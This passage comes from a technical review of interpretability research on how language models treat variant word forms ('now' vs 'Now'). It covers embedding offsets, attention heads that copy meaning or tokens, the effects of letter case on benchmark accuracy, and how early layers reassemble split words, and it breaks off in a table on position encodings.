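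Even so, these findings are compatible with those of Schäfer and colleagues. A model predicts worse when its input no longer distinguishes "Now" from "now". Encoding the difference in a separate vector removes most of that harm, and encoding it in separate tokens, which the model both reads and predicts, can bring a small gain. In both designs, the model can learn what a capital usually signals without having to learn it again for each word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* proposes another way to share information between forms. It keeps a separate embedding for each token but adds the embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes, so "now" and " now" have different token embeddings but share the contributions of their three letters.

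Anthropic's tokenizer partly inspired the marker design. Land and Meister based the boundary markers on Land's earlier reverse engineering of Claude's tokenizer, although their version differs from it. They took the idea of case codes from the same work and from tokenization examples that Anthropic published in 2025. Those examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and include one special token for capitals and another for title case. They may not describe newer models, since Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be the first model to change the tokenizer, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who maintains a tool for counting Claude's tokens. The examples also include no comparison with an otherwise identical Claude without the markers, so they don't show whether the markers help.

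### Forms that never share a context

The coin flips in Schäfer and colleagues' experiment mixed the two copies of every token within each sentence, so both copies of "cat" appeared after the same copy of "the". In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) also cloned the vocabulary, into as many as eight copies, but they wrote each stretch of text entirely in one copy of the vocabulary, so the copies of a word had identical statistics but no neighbors in common.

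Under these conditions, the models largely failed to bring the copies together. A model with 42 million parameters and eight copies needed five times as many training steps as a normal model to reach the same loss. If the copies had shared nothing, each would have had only an eighth of the data to learn from. Even after 131 billion tokens, a model with 15 million parameters had about 17% higher perplexity with two copies than with one, and 36% higher with four. At about one billion parameters, the increase for two copies was still around 16%. The setup differs from Schäfer and colleagues' in several ways, including a context of only 64 tokens, so the size of the increase isn't directly comparable with their results. Most of these results come from single training runs.

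Howe and Wingate call this compartmentalization, meaning that a model learns the same structure separately for each way of presenting it. When they started all copies of a token with the same random vector, the penalty disappeared, even though training could still move the vectors apart. So the network can represent all the copies jointly, but gradient descent doesn't reach that solution when the copies start with unrelated vectors.

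Examples that connect the copies were of limited help. Howe and Wingate added passages written in one copy and then repeated in another, like a text followed by its translation. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few copies their other predictions did not improve. For the billion-parameter model with eight copies, the penalty stayed at 42% or more when such pairs made up to a quarter of the data, and fell to between 21% and 27% when they made up half. With two copies, the pairs made the model slightly worse.

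Howe and Wingate then tried rewarding the model directly for giving the same text similar middle-layer vectors in every copy. In the 15-million-parameter model, this removed over 80% of the penalty with six or eight copies, 26% with four and none with two. They can't explain why more copies make unification easier.

The translation result suggests that a model may be able to convert an unusual form of a word into the normal one on request but still not use what it has learned about the normal form when it processes the unusual one.

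Variants in real text probably fall between the two experiments. A word capitalized at the start of a sentence has ordinary words around it, as in the coin-flip design. A passage written entirely in capitals, or with every word spelled out letter by letter, is closer to a separate compartment because the neighboring words also have the unusual form. Real text still contains links that Howe and Wingate deliberately left out, such as shared punctuation, numbers and word pieces, so their results are a worst case.

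BPE-dropout, a training method from 2020, provides such links between a whole word and its split forms. The tokenizer skips some of its merges at random, so a word that is normally one token sometimes appears as two or more pieces, with the same words around it. Schäfer and colleagues note that methods of this kind can improve language models, whereas their own duplication made them worse. They suggest the results may differ because duplication adds new entries to the vocabulary, while BPE-dropout only varies how the tokenizer uses existing ones. In ordinary training with the canonical tokenization, alternative splits of a common word are rare, so the model has fewer chances to learn what they mean.

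### When in training this happens

Embeddings acquire much of their structure early. In Pythia 12B, Papadimitriou and Prince found that the distances between word embeddings matched human judgments of word similarity about as well after 10,000 of roughly 140,000 training steps as at the end. Agreement with grammatical categories peaked about 15% of the way through training. OLMo 7B gave similar results, except that its agreement with parts of speech continued to rise.

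The embeddings continued to move after that point. Papadimitriou and Prince looked for the pairs of words that had drawn closest together since step 20,000 and found mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. They suggest that such pairs converge as a side effect of the model learning what the rare word means. Like rare surface variants, these pairs have separate entries, similar contexts and few occurrences, so rare surface variants may well converge late too.

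The output vectors change even earlier. He et al. tracked them in Pythia models and found that they reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the smallest Pythia model they studied, with 160 million parameters, they also trained probes to predict from a token's output vector whether the token belonged to a category, such as words for animals. The probes' accuracy was at chance at the start of training, but by step 1,000 they could detect all 35 categories, and their median accuracy reached 87% by the end.

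A probe could score well on "Dog" merely because "dog" was in its training data and the two vectors were alike. As a control, He and colleagues repeated the test with all the forms of a word on the same side of the split. The early rise in accuracy stayed the same, but the final accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. So the early gains did not depend on similarity between forms of the same word, while a small part of the final accuracy did. This may mean that the model first learns roughly what kind of word each token is and only later moves the forms of a particular word close together. However, the control also grouped inflected forms such as plurals, so it is weak evidence about capitals alone.

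*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that features in the middle layers shifted from individual tokens to broader groups during training. The study used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, which shows when each feature becomes important. After one billion training tokens, important features in Pythia 1B included one for the piece "ans", as in "vans", and one for "man", which also responded to "manned". By four billion tokens, a little over 1% of the way through training, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs became important later.

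A feature that responds to "man" inside "manned" depends on the token, while a feature for plural nouns about people must depend on the word's meaning. The shift from the first kind of feature to the second is what one would expect if canonicalization develops during training. But Bayazit and colleagues selected features for their effect on subject–verb agreement and interpreted them by hand, so their examples may not be typical.

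Estimates of when a model learned something can also be too late if they are based on its answers. By step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, He and colleagues could tell from the final hidden state, almost without error, whether a subject was singular or plural. The model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, and using output vectors from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. The hidden state held the information, but not along the direction in which the output vectors for the two verbs differed. A model might similarly have a shared representation of "now" and "Now" for some time before its predictions show it.

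None of these checkpoint studies follows pairs such as "now" and "Now" through training, so the timing of canonicalization is inferred from related changes. The largest model in these studies has 12 billion parameters, and the largest in the experiments that deliberately changed the vocabulary has about one billion. There is no comparable evidence on how much of the difference between forms training removes in the largest current models.

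## Capital letters and leading spaces

When "now" and "Now" are both single tokens, whether a model treats them as the same word depends on how their two rows in the embedding table are related and on what later layers do with the difference. This does not apply to many words written entirely in capitals, because tokenizers usually split them into several tokens.

### A base word plus an offset

A model could represent "Now" as the vector for "now" plus an offset that marks a capital and is the same for every word. Schäfer and colleagues built such an offset into their small models, where it recovered most of what merging the forms had cost. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, looked for offsets in models that had trained with ordinary vocabularies. They write the embedding of a word as

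e(word) = e(base form) + Σ e(change)

where each change is a capital, a plural, a past tense or something similar. To find the offset for capitals, they took all the pairs like "walk" and "Walk" in a vocabulary and averaged the differences:

e(capital) = average of [e(capitalized form) − e(plain form)]

They left out pairs that differ in more than one way, such as "walk" and "Walked".

To test an offset, they added it to a plain word's embedding and had the model identify the result. The prompt was a list with the same vector in all four places, so a model that treats the vector as "Walk" should continue the list with "Walk". They tested the sum itself, and also the sum after it had passed through each of the first ten layers, counting the second test as a success if any of those layers gave the right word. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

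| Change | Form has its own token: sum itself | After early layers | Form has no token: sum itself | After early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| Derived words, such as "walkable" | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

The forms without their own token are the harder test because the model never received them as single vectors during training. It still read 72% of the capitalized ones correctly from the sum. The offset for capitals carried over to these forms far better than the offsets for grammatical endings did. In Spanish, a different model correctly read 97% of the capitalized forms with their own token and 90% of those without one.

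The offset doesn't have to be exact for this to work. Suppose two forms have a cosine similarity of 0.4, which is about the value for near duplicates in earlier measurements. If both vectors have length 1, the difference between them has length √(2 − 2 × 0.4), or about 1.1, so it is longer than either vector. A shared offset can reproduce only the part of that difference common to all words. The rest is specific to each word, and the model can usually identify the word without it.

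Reif and colleagues also removed about 10,000 forms from Llama 3 8B's vocabulary and had the model read and predict these sums instead, training only the offsets. The average score on nine English benchmarks barely changed, from 62.9 to 62.1. However, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 66.5% to 58.2%, a loss that gains on other tests partly offset in the average. They had already excluded derived words and any form that failed the reading test, so the result covers only forms that suit the method. They suspect that the model's last layers are built to distinguish a plain form from its variants, which is difficult when the two share most of their output vector. In the final version of the paper, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) also use the scheme when training new models, and report freeing 10% to 40% of vocabulary entries with little effect on performance.

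Shared offsets may matter less in models with large vocabularies. They worked best in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English word tokens, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, and worse in models with about 40,000, such as Gemma 2 9B. Reif and colleagues conclude that a large vocabulary leads a model to learn each form separately. But their comparison combines capitals with grammatical endings, and the models also differ in ways other than vocabulary size.

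There is less evidence about leading spaces. Reif and colleagues counted only tokens with a leading space as words, so they did not test an offset for the space. The best evidence for such an offset still comes from Schäfer and colleagues' small model.

Models also seem to use something like an offset to change a word's case in their output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks that included putting words in upper case. They found that a key part of the mechanism was a simple addition to the residual stream, typically by an MLP block. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a vector, taken from the outputs of a few attention heads, that makes a model perform a task when a researcher adds it as the model processes a new prompt. One of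 the six main tasks was to repeat a word with a capital first letter. So a model can capitalize "now" by addition, but neither result shows that it removes the capital from "Now" when it reads.

### Heads that copy meaning and heads that copy tokens

If a model represents a word's identity partly separately from its written form, some components might use one and ignore the other. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports attention heads that roughly fit this description.

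Feucht and colleagues started from induction heads, which help a model continue a passage it has seen before. If a text contains "signature", split into the tokens "sign" and "ature", and later "sign" again, an induction head at the second "sign" attends to the earlier "ature" and makes it more likely as the next token. They call these token induction heads. They also found concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of the word that is about to be repeated, where the model tends to keep the meaning of the whole word.

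They identified both kinds of head by activation patching. The model read a passage that repeated itself, then a version with random tokens in place of the first half, leaving nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the first run into the second. If this made the *second* token of the next word more likely, the head had probably carried the whole word. To find token heads, they used strings of random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap.

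Next, they disabled the top-ranked heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages. The model had to continue a list whose entries corresponded to an earlier list of ten words. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Still works | Fails |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Still works |
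| Copy English words | Still works | Still works |
| Rewrite words in upper or title case | Still works | Still works |

The last row is the most relevant to capitalization. With the token heads disabled, the model could still turn a word into capitals, presumably because the concept heads supplied the word. If so, what those heads carry doesn't depend on how the word was capitalized. But the experiment disabled only one kind of head at a time, so a third route could also explain the result.

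Another experiment makes the first explanation more likely. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". If these outputs still work when the language and script change, they probably also work when only the capitalization changes, although Feucht and colleagues did not patch between forms that differed only in case.

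The token heads seem to preserve exact wording. With 32 of them disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Llama 3 8B, copying a short Python program, rewrote a loop as a more compact, roughly equivalent expression. Copying variable names and passwords presumably depends heavily on these heads.

In a second paper, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to separate the two kinds of information within a single vector. Each head has a matrix V, which selects what it reads from the residual stream, and a matrix O, which determines how it writes the result back. Adding up the products for the 80 top-ranked heads of one kind gives a single matrix:

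L = Σ O × V

Multiplying a hidden state by L keeps mostly what those heads would pass on. The test was word arithmetic, where Athens − Greece + China, for example, should give a vector closer to Beijing than to any other word in the test. Accuracy on such analogies was 80% with the concept heads' matrix, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The token heads' matrix did better when the spelling changed, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

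So the vectors for "now" and "Now" could be nearly identical in the directions that the concept heads read, even if their overall cosine similarity is only moderate.

However, the two kinds of information seem to overlap, because plural nouns worked with both matrices. Neither matrix strictly confines the result to a smaller space, although keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 directions did not worsen the results. The arithmetic worked less well on some simple tasks, such as forming present participles, than on capital cities. The results come from one model, Llama 2 7B, and the main ones concern meaning and word endings rather than capital letters.

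### Components that match words across forms

There is little direct evidence that particular components treat "now" and "Now" as the same word. The clearest example is an attention head in the second-to-last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head mainly prevents unwanted repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

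The head often suppresses other forms of the word too. McDougall and colleagues collected cases where it attended strongly to an earlier token. In 42% of them, that token was among the ten whose scores fell most, but another token's score fell further. In 90% of those cases, the token whose score fell furthest was a related form that differed in capitalization, leading space, ending or how the word was split into tokens. In one text that mentioned "SteamVR", the head attended to "VR" and most strongly suppressed " VR" with a leading space. In another, it attended to the fragment "keley" and suppressed " Berkeley".

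This happens partly because the forms have similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in these cases. A head that lowers one token's score will also lower the scores of tokens with similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues think this similarity doesn't fully explain the effect, but they don't give separate figures for capital letters or leading spaces. The model is also small and dates from 2019.

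Other studies are related to this question but don't test it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 Small, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. The test for these heads used exact repeats of random tokens, so it doesn't show whether the heads would connect "Now" with an earlier "now". One "fuzzy" duplicate head didn't stand out on that test but responded to repeated names in ordinary text.

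*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, using two-layer models without MLP blocks. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention with a rule that looked only for exact matches of the current token. This reproduced about 65% of the head's benefit, and also matching the token before it added another 10%. Looser matching could account for some of the remaining quarter. Scherlis observed that the head's copying extended somewhat to tokens with similar meanings, but did not test differences in capitalization separately.

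Some neurons respond differently to different forms of the same word. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons responded to the same inputs in each model. These included early-layer neurons that responded to a single word or word piece, often with several neurons for the same one. Neurons for the same piece could respond differently depending on whether it was a whole word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one.

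None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to replace the vector for "now" with the one for "Now", one layer at a time, and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

### Capitals in whole prompts

Dillitzer and colleagues tested how letter case affects question answering in 13 models. Seven are text models that answer directly, two are text models that reason first, and four also process images. The researchers used the benchmarks' labels to find the correct answer within each prompt, then changed the case of the answer, the rest of the prompt, or both, in 15 different ways. The text tests were MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice, and SQuADv2, in which the model answers from a passage.

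They also measured the share of attention in the model's last layer that went to the answer before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the three tests, this share rose by about 2.8 percentage points when the answer was in alternating case and by 2.1 points when it was in capitals. Title case changed it by less than 0.4 points in most conditions. Tests in German, Spanish and Russian gave similar patterns.

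Dillitzer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models treat unusual case as a sign of importance. That may be partly right, but capitals raised attention to the answer even when the whole prompt was capitalized. On SQuADv2, the answer's share of attention in Qwen2.5 7B was 2.9% with normal case, 5.6% with only the answer in capitals, and 5.5% with the entire prompt in capitals, so contrast with the surrounding text explains almost none of the increase there. Contrast did matter on ARC-Challenge, where the corresponding shares were 6.1%, 8.2% and 6.8%.

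Another possible cause is the number of tokens. The study adds up attention over all the tokens in the answer, so an answer split into five tokens could receive more attention than the same answer in one. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this by comparing two conditions with an alternating-case answer, one surrounded by capitals and the other by lower case. The first added 10.8% to the prompt's token count and the second 4.4%, yet attention to the answer rose about equally. But the answer is written the same way in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of splitting the answer into more tokens.

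They also report that attention rose for sentences whose token IDs were the same before and after the change of case. This can't be right as described, because a model given identical token IDs produces identical results. Gemma 2 provides better evidence because it keeps some capitalized words whole (such as "RUNNING") and still showed the effect.

In a separate experiment with 500 short sentences, they averaged attention over a word's pieces instead of adding it up. Capitals clearly increased this average, while alternating case increased it only slightly, the reverse of the order in the main results. They attribute the weaker effect of alternating case to the sentences being short. But averaging also removes the advantage of having more pieces, which could explain the weaker effect equally well.

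The two text models that reason first hardly seemed to respond to case, and Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning acts as a buffer. Their data don't support this well. They measured attention before the models began reasoning, so reasoning can't have reduced it. These models also gave the answer very little attention to begin with. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised the answer's share of attention by roughly 70% in both Qwen3 4B Thinking (from 0.6% to 1.0%) and Qwen2.5 7B (from 6.1% to 10.4%).

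The accuracy results for the reasoning models are even less informative, because their scores were already so low that they could hardly fall further. Without any change of case, Qwen3 4B Thinking scored 6.8% on ARC-Challenge and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.9%, while guessing would give about 25%. Perhaps the scoring missed the final answers in their output.

### What the accuracy changes mean

Letter case had large and fairly regular effects on the multiple-choice scores of the seven text models that answer directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of these models.

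| How the prompt is written | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B: ARC | Mistral 7B: MMLU-Pro | Mistral 7B: ARC | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case | 30 | 73 | 30 | 75 | 39 | 88 |
| Everything in capitals | 28 | 75 | 30 | 72 | 40 | 88 |
| Answer in capitals, rest in lower case | 44 | 84 | 45 | 85 | 42 | 89 |
| Answer in lower case, rest in capitals | 29 | 72 | 28 | 65 | 37 | 85 |
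| Answer in alternating case, rest in lower case | 21 | 42 | 22 | 62 | 33 | 87 |

The ARC scores are all multiples of 1/117, so that test evidently had only 117 questions, and differences of two or three points on it mean little.

Putting the correct answer in capitals raised accuracy on both multiple-choice tests in all seven models. The obvious explanation is that the capitals give the answer away, since only the correct option has them. Models can detect such a cue. In the experiment with 500 sentences, Dillitzer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B which single word it had focused on most. It named the chosen word 13% of the time when that word was in normal case and 93% when it was in capitals.

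When the answer was the only part in lower case, it stood out just as much, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. The models appear to have learned that capitals mean emphasis, and to have treated the emphasized option as more likely to be right. None of the 15 conditions put a *wrong* option in capitals, which would test this explanation directly because accuracy should then fall.

The all-capitals row is more useful for judging canonicalization because it gives no hint. Most words in such a prompt have different tokens than usual, and many split into more pieces, but these models answer ordinary questions about equally well. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by at most 1.5 points in any of the seven models. The largest drop on ARC-Challenge was 6 points, in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model.

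Their internal states still differ considerably. In a late layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the average cosine similarity with hidden states for normal case was 0.50 for prompts with a capitalized answer and 0.34 for those with alternating case. Without a comparison with unrelated words, it is hard to judge how low these values are. Some difference is useful that late in the network because the model still has to predict capitals.

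Alternating case usually reduced accuracy, even though it also marked the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 14 points across the three tests, but almost all of the loss came from multiple-choice questions. It lost 31 points on ARC-Challenge and fewer than 3 on SQuADv2. Qwen2.5 7B lost 6 points on MMLU-Pro and only 1 on ARC-Challenge.

Canonicalization may have failed because the tokenizer splits an alternating-case answer into short, unfamiliar pieces, and the model didn't recognize the words they spell. Or the model may have recognized the words but taken the odd spelling as a sign of a bad option. Writing every option in alternating case would help separate these explanations, since no option would then look odd beside the others. In the closest condition tested, everything except the correct answer was in alternating case, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same as with normal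 case. But the correct answer was then the only option written normally, which may have made up for any difficulty in reading the rest.

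## How early layers put a split word back together

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n · ort · he · astern, and none of these pieces means north or east. It also splits "Hawaii" into two pieces, Hawai · i, but "hawaii" into four, ha · w · ai · i. Both examples come from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). To treat "Hawaii" and "hawaii" as the same word, the model has to assemble each from different pieces and arrive at similar results. This assembly, called detokenization, takes place at the word's last piece.

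### From single neurons to an inner lexicon

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, credit the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found early-layer neurons (single values inside an MLP block) that respond to the last piece of a split word. One responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split in two. Others responded to compound words or the names of famous people. Some neurons near the output do the reverse, helping the model write a word piece by piece. For example, one might respond to "st" and make "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "straggler".

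A model can't have a separate neuron for every combination of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, while the smallest model in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* has about 12,000 neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that respond to one of 21 compounds, such as "social security", but not to either of its words in other combinations. They found many, but each also responded to many unrelated sequences. However, when they added together the activations of three neurons for "social security", the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Sharing neurons causes little confusion because only one two-token sequence can end at each position. Gurnee and colleagues didn't switch these neurons off to see whether the model stopped recognizing the phrase, so the evidence is correlational.

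As the whole word forms, information about its pieces seems to fade. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and those just before it from the vector at one position. At the last piece of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Other positions showed no such drop. The researchers call this erasure and think it is a side effect of replacing pieces with a word. The information may still be there, however, in a form that the probes, trained on ordinary running text, can't detect.

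They then used the size of the drop to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that Llama 2 treats as units. The search returned about 1,800 sequences, 45% of which were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles, so although erasure is clear on average, it is a poor test of whether the model treats a particular word as a unit.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested this by comparing 10,000 multi-token words with nonwords made by recombining the same pieces, keeping pieces that usually end a word, such as "ing", at the end. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords 89% of the time using the vector at the last piece in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was only 61% using the vector at the second-to-last piece,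 tested on words of three or more pieces. The model therefore seems to detect that a word is complete, not just that its pieces often occur together.

### How a piece finds its partners

For the pieces to combine, the last one has to attend to the right earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that in two-piece words, attention from the second piece to the first was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in early layers, but much less. In later layers, however, the second piece of a split word attended less to the preceding token than single-token words did.

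*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes detokenization as the first of four overlapping stages. It reports that attention is more local in early layers than in later ones, and that models are extremely sensitive to the removal of their first layer. A test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports the idea that early layers work mostly on nearby text. The team cut long prompts down to their last five tokens and compared the vectors at the final position with those from the full prompt. The vectors were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, although even the early layers held some information from further back. With ten tokens of context, the match was closest for word fragments and other less common words, and weaker for punctuation and common words such as "the". This may be because a model can't do much with a fragment until it has combined it with its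 neighbors.

Kamoda and colleagues looked for the same behavior directly in the weights of GPT-2 Small. In this model, the input at each position is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. Leaving out some rescaling, the score that determines how much position i attends to an earlier position j in the first layer is

score = e(i) W e(j) + p(i) W p(j) + four other terms

where W is a fixed matrix for each attention head. The first term depends on which two tokens are involved, and the second on where they are. Both can be calculated without running the model on any text.

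For the piece "iens", Kamoda and colleagues calculated the first term for all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. In head 7, " sap" scored highest, as in "sapiens", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head gave high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". They then tested more generally whether high scores went to tokens that often come directly before the current one in real text. They measured this with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that such a token scores higher than one that doesn't often come before it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.40 for head 1, which mostly attends to repeats of the same token.

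Kamoda and colleagues' examples also suggest that this matching can work whether or not the first piece has a capital letter or a leading space. For "tarian", the two highest scores in head 4 went to "Liber" and " Liber", and for "iens" the same head ranked " sap" first and " Sap" third. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so the pattern may not hold for other words.

The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens. On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as predicted from the weights. But this can't be the whole mechanism, because a single-token word also has a neighbor and usually shouldn't merge with it. Kamoda and colleagues note that something must switch the merging off for such words, and that they haven't found it. Their analysis also covers only where attention goes in the first of the model's 12 layers, and doesn't examine what the model does with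 the information it collects.

### Separating attention from the MLP

To measure what each component contributes, Busigin and Pinter artificially split single-token words and scored each split by canonicity, its similarity to the whole word in late layers. They then paired splits that worked with splits that failed, so that the two splits in each pair had one piece in common.

| Shared piece | Split that works | Split that fails | Source of the difference at the last piece |
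|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po · or (0.91) | err · or (0.48) | What attention brings from the first piece |
| First | fo · lder (0.94) | fo · od (0.51) | The last piece itself and how the model processes it |

In the first kind of pair, both runs start with the same vector at "or". An MLP block works on one position at a time, so it can't produce a difference there until attention has brought in information about "po" or "err". In the second kind, the first piece is the same, so attention has nearly the same information to draw on, and any difference has to come from the last piece.

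For each pair, Busigin and Pinter patched one component's output at the last piece from the working run into the failing run, then measured how similar the late-layer vector was to the one for the donor's whole word. The result is the share of the gap that the copied output closed:

gap closed = (patched − failing) ÷ (working − failing)

In Llama 2 7B, across 6,409 pairs with the same last piece, the average similarity to the donor word was 0.44 without patching and 0.91 in the working runs. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, because Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero) raised the similarity to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap. Patching any other single component had a smaller effect, and patching anything before layer 1 had no effect.

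Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the test on two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version, so the researchers measured similarity slightly differently for both the sequences and the split words. Copying layer 1's attention closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for the two-word sequences, so the effect is mostly specific to assembling words.

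For the 6,254 pairs that shared their first piece, the results were reversed. Copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. The attention outputs within a pair were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for pairs with different first pieces. Swapping in the attention output from a failing run barely harmed a working one.

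Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization begins with two steps. Attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the first step is very good, but the evidence for the second is somewhat weaker because the MLP's output in the "folder" run also contains what it produces for "lder" alone. Copying that output could move the failing run toward "folder" even if it carried no information about how the two pieces combine. Their control, an MLP output from an unrelated word, closed 12% of the gap but doesn't rule this out. A better control would use the output for "lder" after a different first piece.

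Another test shows that the MLP matters, but not that it combines anything. Removing layer 1's MLP output at the last piece lowered canonicity in working splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing layer 0's lowered it about as much, while removing any single MLP output after layer 3 left it above 0.93.

### A weak signal from three heads

In layer 1 of Llama 2 7B, copying the output of attention head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying the outputs of heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, more than the two separate effects combined, so these heads seem to work together.

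When Busigin and Pinter separately patched where the heads attend and what they read there, almost all of the effect came from what they read at the first piece. The heads attend to the first piece in much the same way in both "poor" and "error", but they read different information from it.

The heads' output points only slightly toward the embedding of the whole word. Its average cosine similarity with that embedding was 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 above or below zero, so 0.053 is more than expected by chance, but the output is far from a copy of the word's embedding. This similarity predicted success moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

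Head 27's output seems to depend on the first piece of the split word, not on whether assembly will work. In pairs of splits with the same first piece, the head wrote almost exactly the same vector for both members (similarity 0.998), although assembly succeeded for one and failed for the other. This makes it unlikely that the heads send a general signal that the pieces form a word.

### How longer words come together

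Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six pieces. This time they copied the entire residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find out when it contained most of the information needed. Copying it closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words, and layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece therefore added about three layers, while the next three together added about one.

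The position of the differing piece also mattered. Three-piece words reached the same threshold at layer 3 when they differed in the middle piece and at layer 5 when they differed in the first. Information from the first piece apparently takes longer to arrive because part of it passes through the pieces in between.

To test this, Busigin and Pinter used pairs such as ant · ic · ipa · tion and part · ic · ipa · tion, which differ only in the first piece. They took the run that worked and replaced the vectors at the middle pieces with those from the run that failed. Both runs have the same tokens in the middle, so the vectors there can differ only because of what they received from "ant" or "part". If the last piece received no information from the middle positions, the replacement would have no effect.

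Replacing a single middle position lowered canonicity somewhat. Each middle position mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window came about one layer later for each step toward the end of the word. Replacing all the middle positions at once, in layer 2, lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The drop in five-piece words was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately. So when only one position is replaced, the others partly make up for it, which may be why extra pieces require so few extra layers. The last piece can also attend to the first directly, so information doesn't always have to pass through the middle positions.

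The middle positions may do more than pass on information about the first piece. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used a repetition test like Kaplan and colleagues' to decode the vectors at every piece of a word, in languages ranging from English to Gujarati. In one example, L · ay · la, the vector at "ay" already stood for "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" stood for "Layla" by the fifth. Mehta and colleagues found that models typically build up a word this way, from progressively longer beginnings. Their main model, Qwen3 30B, is newer and larger than any Busigin and Pinter tested. However, decoding "Lay" at a middle position doesn't prove that the model uses it to build "Layla".

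### Why some models need more layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them, attention first brought information to the last piece, and the MLPs' main contribution came in the same layers or shortly afterward. But the number of layers this took varied widely, and the variation correlated with how each model represents position.

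GPT-2 and some other models use learned absolute positions, which add a separate trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama, Gemma and Pythia use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

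The last three columns of the table give the first layer where the residual stream at the last piece had closed at least 80% of the gap. The table includes eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
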